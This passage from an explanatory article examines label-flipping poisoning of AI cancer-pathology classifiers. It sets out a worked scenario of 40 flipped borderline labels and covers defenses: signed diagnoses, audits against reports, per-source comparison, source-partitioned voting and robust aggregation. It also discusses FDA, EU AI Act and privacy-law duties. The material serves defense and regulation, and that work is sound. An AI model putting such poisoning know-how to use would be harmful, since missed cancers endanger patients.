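A useful record includes the original diagnosis, who entered the label, and who changed it and when. An information sheet hosted by IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recommends tracking the origin of AI training data and using digital signatures. A digital signature is a code computed from a record with a secret key, and changing the record afterwards makes the signature invalid. If pathologists signed each diagnosis and someone later altered 40 of them, all 40 would fail the signature check.

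Comparing labels with the original pathology reports would find the same 40. This check works as well on borderline slides as on clear ones because nobody has to judge the tissue, only whether the label matches the diagnosis that the pathologist recorded.

Marini and colleagues estimated 30 seconds to a minute per report. At that rate, checking all 10,000 slides would take about 80 to 170 hours. Checking 500 chosen at random would take at most one working day and have an 87% chance of including at least one of the 40 flips. If a comparison of model versions had already pointed to the band, checking its 120 "benign" labels would take at most two hours and find every flip.

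Records also let developers compare the people or hospitals that supplied the labels. Suppose one account labeled 80 of the band's slides and all 40 flips came from it. Only eight of those 80 slides (10%) would be labeled "cancer", compared with 72 of the other 120 (60%). Retraining without that account's labels would bring the band's score back to 0.60.

A difference this large deserves an inquiry, but smaller ones may arise without poisoning. Experts can differ widely even on the same slides, as the German melanoma panel did. Hospitals also see different patients, so their true rates may differ.

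These checks fail when the error is already in the signed report. If a pathologist wrongly writes "benign", whether deliberately or by mistake, the report still carries a valid signature. A mismatch between a label and its report does not prove tampering, since the software that extracts labels from reports also makes mistakes.

### Training on separate parts of the data

The voting defense described earlier trains classifiers on separate parts of the data so that each altered sample affects only one vote. It would do little to protect the band if the slides were divided without regard to their source. With 11 parts, each would hold about 18 of the band's slides and three or four of the flips. The share labeled "cancer" would still be about 40% in a typical part, so most of the 11 classifiers would vote "benign".

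The guarantee also covers only about two altered labels. Even with correct labels, chance variation among such small groups would lead only about eight of the 11 classifiers to vote "cancer", and three altered labels could reverse an 8–3 vote.

Dividing the data by source works better when the flipped labels come from one source. Suppose the suspicious account belongs to a hospital that supplied 80 of the band's slides, and four other hospitals supplied 30 each. All 40 flips then affect only the classifier trained on that hospital's slides, and the other four would usually outvote it. The disagreement would also point to the hospital where the problem began.

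Voting by source trains a separate classifier on each laboratory's data, so each one has fewer samples and learns only that laboratory's stains and patients. All of them may become less accurate as a result. The vote also cannot protect against mislabeled samples of a rare tumor that only the affected hospital sees.

Hospitals that train a model together without sharing slides can use a related defense called Byzantine-robust aggregation, which limits the influence of any hospital whose changes to the model differ greatly from the others'. Abtahi and colleagues list it as the primary defense for their multi-hospital pathology scenario, but elsewhere in the paper they call it inadequate against sophisticated attacks. A few dozen flipped labels in one band might not make a hospital's changes look unusual, since honest hospitals' changes also differ.

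### What the FDA asks

The FDA has addressed data poisoning directly, but only in a draft. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) proposes what manufacturers should include when they ask it to authorize an AI-enabled device. The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA marks the document "Not for implementation".

The draft's cybersecurity section lists data poisoning among the risks that manufacturers should address in submissions for "cyber devices", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines these, roughly, as devices with software that can connect to the internet and may be vulnerable to attack. The list also includes model theft, data leakage, bias and performance drift.

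Another law firm's summary, Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, says the draft defines data poisoning as deliberately injecting "inauthentic or maliciously modified data". That definition covers a planted label flip but not an honest labeling mistake, though both can have the same result for patients. A manufacturer that treats wrong labels only as a security problem could therefore overlook honest mistakes, which are the more common cause.

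The FDA had not finalized the draft by the start of October 2026. In an earlier agenda, it had put the final version on its B-list, for documents it publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the guidance is now one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

Section 524B is already law. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* says manufacturers of cyber devices must address security objectives that include authenticity and integrity. Signed diagnoses and records of label changes would support both objectives. But training labels are usually stored in a hospital's or developer's database, not in the finished device, so securing the device does not necessarily secure the labels.

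### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data, which the article calls data poisoning. The same duty covers attacks on pretrained components, which would include a pathology encoder.

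Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. That is fair if they mean a prescribed test, since Article 15 doesn't specify how many borderline slides to test or how far sensitivity may fall. But the Act does address poisoning. Article 10 also sets duties on data quality, including how developers label and clean their data, and these apply to honest mistakes as well as attacks.

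These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment delayed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date should apply to medical devices, because it covers products that EU safety law already regulates, and the Act places medical devices in that group rather than with stand-alone uses such as hiring software. A device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is normal for software that helps diagnose cancer.

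Until then, the EU's medical device rules apply on their own. They require manufacturers to take account of information security when developing software but do not mention data poisoning.

Abtahi told Karolinska Institutet in an interview that the Act "helps, but it won't solve everything on its own". He pointed to its requirements for monitoring devices after sale and reporting serious incidents, which could make problems easier to detect. Detecting a threshold shift this way would depend on someone first recognizing that a group of missed cancers was not due to chance.

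### Whether privacy law gets in the way

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws make poisoning harder to detect, citing the US health information law, HIPAA, and the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR. Both limit how hospitals can combine and analyze patient records, and an attack spread across many patients or hospitals may be visible only in combined records.

The paper's best example is a hypothetical attack that does not involve slides. In it, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics with scripted medical histories, and software writes these into the health records that later train other models. To find the pattern, a hospital would have to compare the visits of many identifiable patients, most of whom had done nothing suspicious, so privacy law plainly matters.

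The researchers claim in the paper's abstract that privacy rules substantially delay detection, but their analysis doesn't support a claim that strong. They present no measurement of the delay, and they acknowledge that both laws allow some processing for health care operations and security. They describe the difficulties as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". They add that most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies because of compliance risk, which suggests that caution may be as much of an obstacle as the law.

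Most checks for flipped labels do not require patients' identities. For example, a developer can compare two model versions or send disputed slides for blind review. Neto and colleagues did their blind review with anonymized slides under the GDPR and released most of their dataset publicly. Hospitals that cannot share slides can still run such checks on their own data.

Privacy becomes a bigger problem when a check requires more information about the patient. Extra stains, a second biopsy and later outcomes are the best evidence for borderline slides, but full anonymization removes the link between slide and patient needed to obtain them. The hospital can preserve that link by replacing names with codes and keeping the key, but the coded slides still count as personal data under the GDPR. So do records of who labeled each slide, because they concern staff. A developer would therefore have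 to arrange access to the key and the labeling records before collecting the slides.
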